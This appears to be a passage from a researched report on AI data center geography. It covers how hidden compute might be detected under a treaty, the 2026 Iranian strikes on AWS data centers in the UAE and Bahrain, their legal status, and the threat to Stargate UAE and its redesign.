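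Digging out space for an underground data center would be visible. If 10 MW of equipment needs about 2,000 square meters, 130 MW needs 26,000. With six-meter ceilings, builders would have to remove at least 156,000 cubic meters of rock, about as much as for two kilometers of two-lane road tunnel. Satellites can see the spoil heaps and truck traffic from a dig that size, but road building and mining produce them too, and using an old mine would require less new digging. Intelligence agencies can sense underground construction in other ways, but *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that these may not distinguish a data center from anything else built underground.

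The heat also has to be removed. In a year, 130 MW adds up to about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> joules, enough to warm a 450-meter cube of rock by 20°C. Rock conducts heat far too slowly to spread it that evenly, so air or water must carry it to the surface. An observer might see the outlets, as well as the power lines or a power plant. The halls, racks and chips would stay out of sight, and without rows of fans to count, estimates of capacity would be much rougher than those for Abilene or Horinger.

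People and spare parts would also have to keep arriving at a hidden data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Many repairs require someone to clean or replug a cable by hand. The need for manual repairs is the main reason the paper considers underwater data centers a less likely hiding place than underground or disguised ones.

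### Computing inside an industrial site

According to the same paper, an ordinary industrial building would be even easier to use, because deliveries and staff there attract little attention. The chips take up little space. 100,000 H100e of the Nvidia chips used at Colossus 2 would fit into about 560 racks, which is not many truckloads for a large factory.

Power and cooling equipment is harder to overlook. At Colossus 1, an analyst with older pictures of the former factory could spot the substations, turbines and cooling units that xAI added around it. However, heavy industry also uses a lot of power and cooling. An aluminum smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws roughly 800 MW continuously, so adding a 130 MW data center would raise the site's demand by only about 16%.

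If an automated classifier searched a whole country and wrongly flagged just 1% of buildings, analysts would have to check 10,000 buildings for every million searched to find perhaps one hidden data center. They would need a tip, a shipping record or a utility's data to shorten the list.

### Many small sites

Small sites have fewer features that an outsider could recognize. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed how detection changes with size when nobody is trying to hide the site.

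| Size (H100e) | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Not feasible from the outside |

The smallest of these fits in a 12-meter shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW worldwide, so a hundred more would be hard to notice.

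Small sites would suit inference better than training, which requires the chips to keep exchanging results. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) described a Google DeepMind method that cuts the bandwidth needed for this by a factor of 100. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralized training run had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model.

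A few large sites linked by fiber, like Microsoft's in Wisconsin and Georgia, avoid much of this difficulty, but each one is as easy to detect as any other campus.

Dispersal also increases the number of places where something can go wrong. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines how someone might evade a proposed treaty that would require states to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI, a research institute that favors such a treaty, simulated training over ordinary internet connections. It found that also limiting each unregistered cluster's memory to that of 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes) would nearly double the evader's costs and require five times as many sites. The evader would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. No such treaty exists, so a state today could use fewer,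 larger sites.

### China's 40-city network

China already has a network that is supposed to make distant data centers work together. The Future Network Test Facility opened on December 3, 2025 and links 40 cities with 55,000 km of fiber. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post based on press reports, repeats the project's claim that the combined system is 98% as efficient as a single data center.

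The project's director, Liu Yunjie, said that each step in training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes about 16 seconds on the network, and would take over 20 seconds longer without it. Over the 500,000 steps that Liu considers typical, training would take about 93 days with the network and at least 208 without it. But Liu didn't name a model trained this way, and the reported figures don't include the number of chips or how far apart they were.

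The one demonstration with enough detail to check is less impressive than it sounds. The team sent 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in under 1.6 hours, compared with an estimated 699 days on the regular internet. The first figure works out to about 100 gigabits a second:

72 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes × 8 / 5,760 s = 10<sup>11</sup> bits per second

The second implies a speed of under 10 megabits a second, slower than many home internet connections. In a standard Nvidia H100 server, each chip has its own 400-gigabit network link, four times the speed of the telescope transfer. The network may have more capacity than this test used, but the test doesn't show that it can replace the links inside a data center.

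It is therefore well established that the network exists and moves large files quickly, but not that anyone has trained a leading model across many of its cities. The network is a poor example of hidden compute because the government publicized it.

### The military complex near Beijing

Claims that a particular site hides an AI data center can rest on little evidence, as speculation about Beijing Military City shows. The Financial Times reported signs of underground construction at the complex, which covers about 1,500 acres (6 square kilometers) southwest of the capital. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggested that it might conceal a huge AI data center. Webster argued that the site is large and heavily guarded, that a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat, and that training works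 best in one place.

Webster also acknowledged that there was no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. He thinks the complex is probably a military command center, which would also be large, guarded and tunneled, so these features are almost no evidence of a data center. The lake shows only that cooling would be possible.

The size comparison is also misleading. Webster compares the complex with a Meta campus in Louisiana of about 92 acres, but that figure is the floor space Meta originally planned for its Hyperion buildings, 4 million square feet. The site covered 2,250 acres even before Meta bought more land, so Hyperion is larger than Beijing Military City.

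Webster adds that a government running a secret program would hide the evidence. That is true, but by that reasoning the lack of evidence is compatible with a data center under any military base in China. Signs of a new power supply of 100 MW or more, outlets for that much heat, or chip deliveries would be much better grounds for suspicion.

### Published estimates of detection

The literature on verifying AI agreements mostly gives size thresholds and verbal judgments rather than probabilities. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal. They base their 10,000 H100e threshold for unhidden sites on a single analysis of public images and say concealment needs more study.

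They also set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster by counting chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remaining 4.5 million is traceable too, which leaves around a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster can't have more chips than that, and it would almost certainly have far fewer, because the missing chips probably have many owners and a million H100s in one place would need about 1.3 GW.

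MIRI considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep the dispersed training in its scenario secret, but doesn't give a probability. Its judgment assumes four things that aren't true today: the treaty is in force, governments have already located most existing chips, whistleblowers have protection, and inspectors have access. The underwater data center paper concludes that a large underwater site could perhaps escape detection completely, but that observers would more likely notice it during construction or maintenance.

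The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to model covert AI projects quantitatively. It wrote *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. *Additional research for Plan A* calls the group's modeling of covert projects a current best guess and lists the topic for further research.

A simple calculation shows why good numbers are scarce. Many of these authors rely on the chance that someone involved will talk. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of exposing the project in any year, the chance of exposure within *t* years is:

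P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n × t</sup>

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 529 listed contributors to Llama 3, not including the people who built and maintained the data centers. If each of 500 people had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of revealing a secret project, the chance of exposure over three years would be 78%. At 1 in 10,000, it would be 14%. Nobody knows which rate is closer for a closely guarded state project, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, which people under the same surveillance don't. The paper calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear and adds that the number of people who could reveal a project may fall as AI takes over more of the research.

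### What state intelligence can add

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods because a state could evade them. But building a data center underground or in disguise costs more and involves more people, any of whom might reveal it.

Intelligence agencies can look for those people, intercept communications, break into computer networks and use their own satellites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds customs data on key components and reports from local residents. Chips may be the best lead, since anyone building a hidden data center still has to get them from one of a few manufacturers.

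The nuclear record suggests that these sources matter more than satellite images. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found that national intelligence had been the main source of tips about undeclared nuclear facilities, and that experts considered it irreplaceable. In Syria, American analysts had seen a large building at al-Kibar in satellite images, but they identified it as a nuclear reactor only in 2007, with the help of photographs taken on the ground. A disguised data center could likewise be seen without being identified. The record also makes detection look more reliable than it is, because it leaves out facilities that nobody found.

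The public doesn't know how well government agencies can find AI compute. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that agencies develop ways to monitor it without the other country's cooperation. This suggests that the think tank considers present methods inadequate, though outsiders can't see classified work.

Public silence is not good evidence that a site has escaped notice, because a government could know about a hidden data center and say nothing. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg think the US government probably knew about the Chinese silos long before the researchers did, and may have kept quiet to protect its sources.

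Even the best intelligence would leave some doubt, and governments would have to decide how much to accept. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recalls the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when Washington and Moscow disagreed about how many inspections a full ban would need. Each side's number reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty was tolerable, not a seismologist's estimate. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors on the ground.

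## The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, March 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. In Bahrain, a nearby strike also damaged an AWS data center. AWS had operated openly in Bahrain since 2019 and in the UAE since 2022.

The war had begun on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states, including the UAE and Bahrain, both of which host American bases. In the commentary *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, describe the strikes on Amazon's data centers as the first physical attack on public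 cloud infrastructure.

### What Amazon confirmed and what Iran claimed

| Date (2026) | Event | Who confirmed or claimed it |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Direct hits on two data centers in the UAE | AWS |
| March 1 or 2 | Damage to a data center in Bahrain from a strike nearby | AWS |
| Late March | New disruption in Bahrain after drone activity | Amazon |
| April 1 | Fire at a company's site in Bahrain after an Iranian attack | Bahrain's interior ministry, without naming the company |
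| July 21 | Destruction of Amazon's central site in Bahrain | Iran's Revolutionary Guards only |

AWS didn't mention an attack at first. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, AWS said that "objects" had struck a data center around 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on March 1, causing sparks and fire, and that the fire department had cut the power. Nearly 36 hours later, AWS attributed the damage in both countries to drones, as w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) reported.

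Published accounts disagree about when the strikes happened. The RUSI commentary puts the UAE strikes before sunrise on March 1, but 4:30 a.m. Pacific time is 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) dates the second UAE hit and the damage in Bahrain to March 2. Customers reported outages in two parts of the UAE operation on March 1, which suggests that both UAE hits happened that day. The time difference may explain some of the disagreement, because the afternoon of March 1 on the American west coast is already March 2 in the Gulf.

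The later events in Bahrain are less well documented. When Reuters reported the disruption in late March, the AWS status page didn't list a new incident, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). But an Amazon spokesperson said the company was helping customers move elsewhere.

The link between Amazon and the April 1 fire comes from an unnamed Financial Times source, cited in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. The Revolutionary Guards claimed a strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain, apparently in the same week. The fire was very likely at an Amazon site, since AWS also lost a second part of its Bahrain operation that month.

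There is much less evidence for the July claim. The Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed the site with missiles, but Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) noted that nobody had independently verified this. Bahrain, the United States and Amazon made no immediate comment. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reported no effect on Amazon's services, but that is weak evidence against a strike, because the Bahrain operation had been offline since April.

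### From a local outage to permanent data loss

AWS divides its cloud into 39 regions, each with at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. The UAE and Bahrain are separate regions with three zones each.

AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. ServerNews' *Иран всё-таки «добил» облако AWS в Бахрейне* (2026), which draws on The Register, reports that the March strikes affected zones 2 and 3 in the UAE and partly affected zone 1. People in the UAE lost access to banking and food delivery apps. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank said a regional IT disruption had taken down its app and online services, The Stack reported, but the bank didn't name AWS.

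Early reports underestimated how long the disruption would last. On March 3, *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) described it as localized and limited, and AWS reported progress with repairs in the UAE. A month later, Amazon said in an internal memo that one zone in each region was "hard down" and another was impaired but working. *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones “Hard Down” in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Amazon had no date for a return to normal and told its teams to keep only the capacity they needed to help customers leave.

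At the end of April, AWS said that neither region could support customers' applications. It suspended billing in both and expected repairs to take several months, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*. Reuters could not determine the extent of the damage.

In its most recent major update, on September 15, AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region or only in zone 2 in the UAE. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) adds that AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had already moved to other regions. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that AWS hasn't disclosed how much data it lost or how many customers this affected.

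Some headlines overstated the announcement. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) suggests that Amazon had given up on the buildings, but the passages it quotes are about access to data and computing resources. AWS also said it was replacing damaged infrastructure in the UAE and remained committed to customers in Bahrain.

### Why the backup zones weren't enough

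A customer that runs its software in two zones is well protected against independent failures, because it can normally keep working if one zone fails. AWS keeps the zones far enough apart that a local fire or power cut is unlikely to affect more than one, but within 100 km of each other so that data can travel between them quickly.

For illustration, suppose that each of three zones has a 1% chance of a serious outage in any year. If the outages are independent, the chance that at least two zones have one in the same year is:

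3 × 0.01<sup>2</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>3</sup> = 0.0003

That is about once in 3,400 years. If there is also a 1% yearly chance of a war that disables at least two zones, the total rises to about 1%, or once in a century, and almost all of it comes from the war. More zones in the same area would help little if the same war could reach them.

Long repairs make the problem worse, because a second zone can fail before the first is restored. This happened in Bahrain, where AWS lost one zone in March and another in April. The second loss took the whole region offline. AWS said the damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand".

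The surviving zones also need enough spare capacity. Three equal zones can absorb the loss of one only if each normally runs at no more than two-thirds of capacity. If two zones fail when all three are running at two-thirds, the remaining one can carry only half the usual load. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, similarly warned Chan about losing several data centers within one zone.

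Copies in another region saved most customers. This is awkward for governments that want to keep important data inside their own borders. The RUSI commentary contrasts that policy with Estonia's "data embassy", a copy of state data kept abroad, and with Ukraine, which expanded its digital public services while under Russian attack.

### The dispute over Iran's purpose

Iran has given several reasons for the attacks. In March, state television reported that the Revolutionary Guards wanted to identify the data centers' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports more simply that Iran attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The later strike claimed in Bahrain was retaliation for assassinations, according to *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*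 (Ynet). In July, the Revolutionary Guards cited an American attack on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026).

Amazon shares a $9 billion US military cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and it hosts Maven, a military system built by the software company Palantir. But there is no public evidence that any armed force used the damaged data centers. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, points out that American rules generally require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on Defense Department premises, unless an official approves an exception.

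According to the legal analysis, a military would more likely use Gulf data centers to run AI than to store data, because nearby computers respond faster. The faster response matters for systems that process live sensor data, but much less for language models.

Jarnecki and Sylvia think Iran very probably hit the UAE data centers on purpose, since the buildings are large and Iran's other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise. They also think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used them. They see the strikes mostly as a message to anyone who supports American military power. Iran may also have wanted to damage the Gulf states' reputation as safe places to invest, and to make ordinary people feel the war through failed payments and apps.

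Iran's changing explanations support this view because they fit retaliation and pressure better than a plan to disable a known military system. Its other threats were also broad. After the March strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices of American technology companies. The evidence that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain data center in early March is weaker, since the drone may have been aimed at something else nearby.

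The strikes mainly hurt AWS customers in the Gulf and did little harm to Amazon's overall business. AWS had record revenue of $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, even though neither its UAE region nor its Bahrain region was working properly.

Iran may have seen some of its threats as a response in kind. *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai* (Morales) reports that Iran threatened Nvidia, Microsoft and others in the second week of March, after an alleged strike on a bank in Tehran that killed several employees. The article doesn't say that a data center was hit, so the bank strike isn't clearly comparable to the attacks on Amazon. The article also mentions an Iranian strike on an Oracle data center in early April, but cites no confirmation from Oracle or a government.

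### When a mixed-use data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict divides objects into military objectives, which a party to a war may attack, and civilian objects, which it may not. Iran, Israel and the United States haven't joined the 1977 treaty that sets out the definition, but Just Security describes the definition as universally accepted. A data center is a military objective if it meets both of these conditions:

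- Through its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

To meet the first condition, the particular building has to serve the military or be expected to, so Amazon's contract with the Pentagon isn't enough by itself. A data center that stores military intelligence or runs military AI would qualify, but one that had only trained a model before the war would not, because destroying it would no longer hinder the enemy.

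An attacker also has to establish this before the attack. Under the prevailing view, it must treat an object as civilian when in doubt, although lawyers disagree about how much doubt is acceptable. Iran said it wanted to identify the data centers' role, which is a poor legal defense because it suggests that Iran didn't yet know what it was. If no military was using the buildings or almost certain to use them, the strikes were unlawful.

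If a military was using them, each entire building became a military objective, including the servers that held only civilian data. The attack would still have to be proportionate, meaning that the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. There are two views of what counts as civilian harm:

- The United States and Israel don't count damage to the civilian parts of a building that an attacker can't strike separately. They do count harm to people and to other buildings.
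- The International Committee of the Red Cross also counts the civilian parts, such as servers that the attacker could identify as purely civilian.

Under either view, failed banking apps would count only if they led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. An interruption of medical services would count if it endangered patients. Backup copies reduce the attacker's expected advantage, because a military that can move its work to another data center loses little when one is destroyed.

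The law also requires a state that uses commercial data centers for military work to take feasible steps to protect civilians from attacks, for example by keeping military systems in separate buildings. It isn't publicly known whether the United States or its partners did so in the Gulf, and the legal analysis reaches no final conclusion on whether the strikes were lawful.

### How far the case applies to large AI campuses

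The Gulf strikes are good evidence that an attacker at war can put nearby commercial data centers out of service for months. Ordinary data center security doesn't prevent such strikes, because fences, guards and cameras are meant to stop intruders. But the UAE and Bahrain are within a few hundred kilometers of Iran, so the strikes are weak evidence about sites deep inside the United States or China.

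The length of the outage is a poor measure of how long repairs take, because continuing danger probably prolonged it. Iran and the United States were still fighting in July, and Amazon had little reason to install expensive equipment where another strike might destroy it. The long disruption may have resulted from moderate damage. AWS reported no destroyed buildings in March, though the full extent of the damage isn't public.

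There is also no public figure for the size of the damaged buildings or the number of AI chips inside. The buildings served many customers whose work could move to other regions, but an AI developer that depends on two or three campuses might not find enough spare chips elsewhere to continue a large training run. It could still keep a copy of the unfinished model at another site, and would then lose only time and equipment.

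Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of deterrence that relies on the threat of sabotage. The strikes support its assumption that data centers are hard to protect, at least for sites this close to an attacker. They did not test MAIM itself, because Iran was already at war and wasn't trying to stop a particular AI project.

Jarnecki and Sylvia expect cheap energy and state investment funds to keep drawing data centers to the Gulf. Iran has since threatened Stargate UAE, a much larger AI campus.

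## Stargate UAE: a Gulf campus located, threatened and redesigned

Stargate UAE is an AI data center under construction near Abu Dhabi for OpenAI. Its planned capacity is 1 GW, ten times that of the Ajman data center. A month after the strikes on Amazon, Iran threatened to destroy Stargate UAE. Emirati officials have since reconsidered the design of the much larger campus around it.

### Why American companies chose the Gulf

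American companies went to the Gulf for power and fast approval, the same reasons they went to Texas, and also for money. Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish* points to the region's cheap energy and large state investment funds. It cites an April 2026 Deutsche Bank note that ranked Saudi Arabia and the UAE the third and fourth most attractive places to develop data centers, behind Virginia and Texas. Local opposition in the United States adds to the Gulf's appeal. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that some American counties already have moratoriums on new data centers and that bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing.

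The companies that would use Gulf compute also depend on Gulf investors. State-backed funds from the region are among the main backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, according to a Bloomberg report in the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah (2026). In November 2026, OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government use of AI. At the time, regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

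Energy in the UAE is cheap, but the country is small. At full capacity, the planned 5 GW campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current power demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). That implies national demand of about 20 GW. The same 5 GW would be less than 1% of US power generation.

The main obstacle was access to chips. The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* explains that Washington had restricted exports of advanced technology to the UAE because of its close ties to China. President Trump and the Emirati government resolved this with a deal in May 2025. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return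 for access to Nvidia chips and other American technology. The UAE may already have cut those ties, since DW's *How the Iran war impacts Abu Dhabi's AI plans* (2026) cites a think tank report that it had severed all AI ties with China in 2023.

The United States approved the export of thousands of chips to the UAE in November 2025. In July 2026, it moved the UAE into an export-control category for close partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. G42, the state-backed AI company that leads the project, can now buy advanced chips without seeking US approval for each purchase.

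This change matters for a 1 GW site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* cites reports that G42, Oracle or both could acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. At Colossus 2's 2.1 kilowatts per chip, those would use about 210 MW, so filling 1 GW would have taken nearly five years. Newer chips that each use more power would shorten this somewhat.

### What the plan includes and how much is running

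The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5 GW campus powered by nuclear, solar and gas. It would cover 10 square miles (26 square kilometers), more than seven times the area of Stargate Abilene. G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies, and only American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers could use the compute. The National's later article, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025), gives the area as 19.2 square kilometers. The plan may have shrunk, or officials may have measured different land.

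Stargate UAE is the first 1 GW of the campus. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, with Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investment company SoftBank as partners. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promised the first 200 MW for 2026.

The target date for the first 200 MW has slipped within 2026. In December 2025, the head of the Emirati state investment company Mubadala expected it in the third quarter. The ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May that it would come online "very soon". By September, the developer Khazna was aiming for the fourth quarter, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*.

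On November 23, 2026, Epoch AI listed the site as under construction, with 0 MW running. It projected that the first two buildings would open on December 1, but a projection doesn't show that they did. Epoch AI has one high-resolution picture of the site, from November 16, 2025, which shows two partly built structures. Epoch AI judged that they were three to six months behind the building at Ajman but rising faster, so it expected both projects to open in December 2026. Ajman had slipped by more than a year, which makes it an unreliable basis for the estimate. The best-supported figure for running capacity in early December 2026 is 0 MW.

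The UAE Embassy expects 500 MW in 2026, but this is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. Khazna was promising only 200 MW in September, and the 2025 picture shows no clear sign of a third building.

Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW to hold about 253,000 H100e, three times the compute of Huawei's Horinger campus and 17% of Colossus 2's. It projects 2.02 million H100e on 1 GW in January 2028, more compute than any site has today. That forecast assumes that builders started eight more buildings within months of the November 2025 picture. It also assumes much more power-efficient chips, with about 2,200 H100e per megawatt in the remaining 800 MW, compared with 1,265 in the first two buildings.

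Saudi Arabia has plans of similar size through Humain, an AI company backed by its sovereign wealth fund. Fortune's *The Gulf AI boom is driving the race to control the data* (2026) reports a target of 1.9 GW by 2030, while Bloomberg reports plans for more than 6 GW without giving a date. The trade publication DIGITIMES reports that Elon Musk's xAI was working with Humain on a roughly 500 MW site. Amazon's latest commitment is far smaller, up to 50 MW by 2028.

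### The April 2026 video

On April 3, 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video in which their spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, threatened "complete and utter annihilation" of energy and technology sites in the region if the United States attacked Iran's power plants. The threat covered Israeli infrastructure and companies with American shareholders. w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) notes that Iran had shortly before named 18 technology companies as targets, including G42, Oracle and Nvidia. The video also singled out one building site, Stargate UAE. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) describes this as the first such threat against a particular facility.

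After Zolfaghari's statement, the video zoomed in on Abu Dhabi in Google Maps and stopped at a patch of apparently empty desert. According to a caption, nothing stayed hidden from Iran, "though hidden by Google". The video then switched to what Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* (2026) calls a night-vision view, which showed the data center in the same place. It isn't clear whether this image was infrared or an ordinary one tinted in editing. Google may not have hidden the site, because map images are often older than the newest buildings.

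The video alone was weak evidence that Iran had found the site. A DW fact check found that doctored satellite pictures had become far more common during the war, partly because AI tools make them easy to produce. In September, two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters, which noted that the location had not been public. Their confirmation shows that Iran had the right place, though it doesn't authenticate the pictures. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran attacked during the war.

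Iran could have found the campus from satellite images and public information. The Space Review estimates that Iran's Russian-built Khayyam satellite has a resolution of 0.7 meters, and considers it highly likely that Russia also supplies Iran with images. Land clearing began in June 2025 and would have been visible even in free satellite images. The partners had published the emirate, the approximate area and the construction schedule, and more than 5,000 people were working at the site by December. An analyst therefore only had to find one very large new building site in one emirate, which is much easier than searching a whole country for an unannounced data center.

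Secrecy may have kept the exact address from the public, but it gave little protection against a state with satellites, and it gave Iran something to reveal. A company can't move a half-finished campus once an enemy has found it, so the secrecy would have had to last for the life of the buildings to be useful. The missing address could still have made an attack harder for a group without access to satellite images.

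### The redesign that Reuters described

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after Iran started firing at its neighbors, six unnamed people told Reuters. The six included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them said the 5 GW project would probably become a network of data centers across the UAE instead of a single campus.

Officials were also considering building some of the data centers underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Three of the sources said the redesign included air defenses such as interceptors and electronic jamming. Another mentioned blast-resistant concrete and extra backup systems for power and cooling.

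Reuters couldn't determine how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and schedule. The headline *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) presents the split as already happening, although the article says the plan is unconfirmed. The headline also mixes up the two parts of the project. The $30 billion is the cost of the 1 GW Stargate cluster, which two of Reuters' sources expected to continue at its present site with some added protection. The dispersal would apply to the other 4 GW.

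G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review for security and resilience. This is compatible with the sources' account, because the sources also expected the first phase to go ahead, and a review could change the later phases without affecting current work. OpenAI said it was making good progress and didn't address the redesign.

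### What dispersal and hardening buy, and what they cost

Dispersal reduces the chance of losing everything at once, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the average loss. Suppose that each of *n* equal sites has an independent chance *p* of going out of service during a war:

Chance of losing every site = p<sup>n</sup>

Chance of losing at least one site = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If *p* is 20%, a single 5 GW campus has a 20% chance of total loss. With five 1 GW sites, the chance of losing all of them falls to 0.03%, but the chance of losing at least one rises to 67%. The average loss is 1 GW in both cases. An operator that can move its work between sites would much prefer the five sites, because losing one leaves it with 80% of its capacity.

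The chances aren't really independent, however, because the UAE is small enough for the same war to reach every site, as Amazon learned with its availability zones. A network extending to other countries would protect the compute better, but the UAE wants the compute at home.

Each of the five sites also needs its own power supply, cooling equipment and staff, along with fiber links if companies want to train one model across them. Air defenses that could have protected one campus would have to cover several places. If the defenders can't protect every site as well as they could have protected the campus, *p* may be higher for each site than it was for the campus. But an attacker would have to find and strike more places to do the same damage.

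Dispersal is unlikely to hide the project. Even one-tenth of the planned campus would have 500 MW of capacity, nearly three times the power of Horinger, which analysts have tracked with satellite imagery.

Hardening could turn a long outage into a short one, but Brookings warns that it is costly and may not reliably protect a site against sustained drone attacks or disruption of its power supply. At the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI uses for all sites, 5 GW would cost about $190 billion, so spending another 5% on protection would add $9.5 billion. The real percentage isn't public, and underground construction could raise it considerably. Construction delays may cost as much as the protection itself, since companies came to the Gulf partly for speed.

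Insurance is another cost. According to The Next Web, an analyst quoted by Reuters asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. The comparison exaggerates how easily one drone could destroy a campus, since Amazon reported no destroyed buildings in March, but an insurer would also have to consider the income lost during an outage as long as Amazon's. In July, Iran claimed to have hit Amazon in Bahrain with missiles. The claim initially had little support, but Bloomberg reports that satellite pictures showed damage to two of the company's data centers.

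None of this changes the exposure of the first 1 GW much. That is the part Iran threatened, and it is close to a military target and apparently staying where it is.

### The debate over hosting American AI abroad

Supporters of Gulf data centers argue that they give American companies power that is hard to get at home. This is a good argument for an individual company with chips and no grid connection, but it is less convincing for the country as a whole. According to Brookings, the United States is still one of the fastest places in the world to get power. Gulf campuses also compete with American ones for the same chips and much of the same electrical equipment.

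The Commerce Department also stresses location, since nearly half the world's people live within 3,200 km of the UAE. Brookings agrees that data centers near users can respond faster. But that advantage is small for language models, which take far longer to generate an answer than the signal takes to travel. Data laws are a better reason to build nearby. An industry executive told Fortune that some customers' data can't leave their country, and that local demand alone was enough for significant growth. That would justify building data centers for Gulf customers, but probably not 5 GW of capacity.

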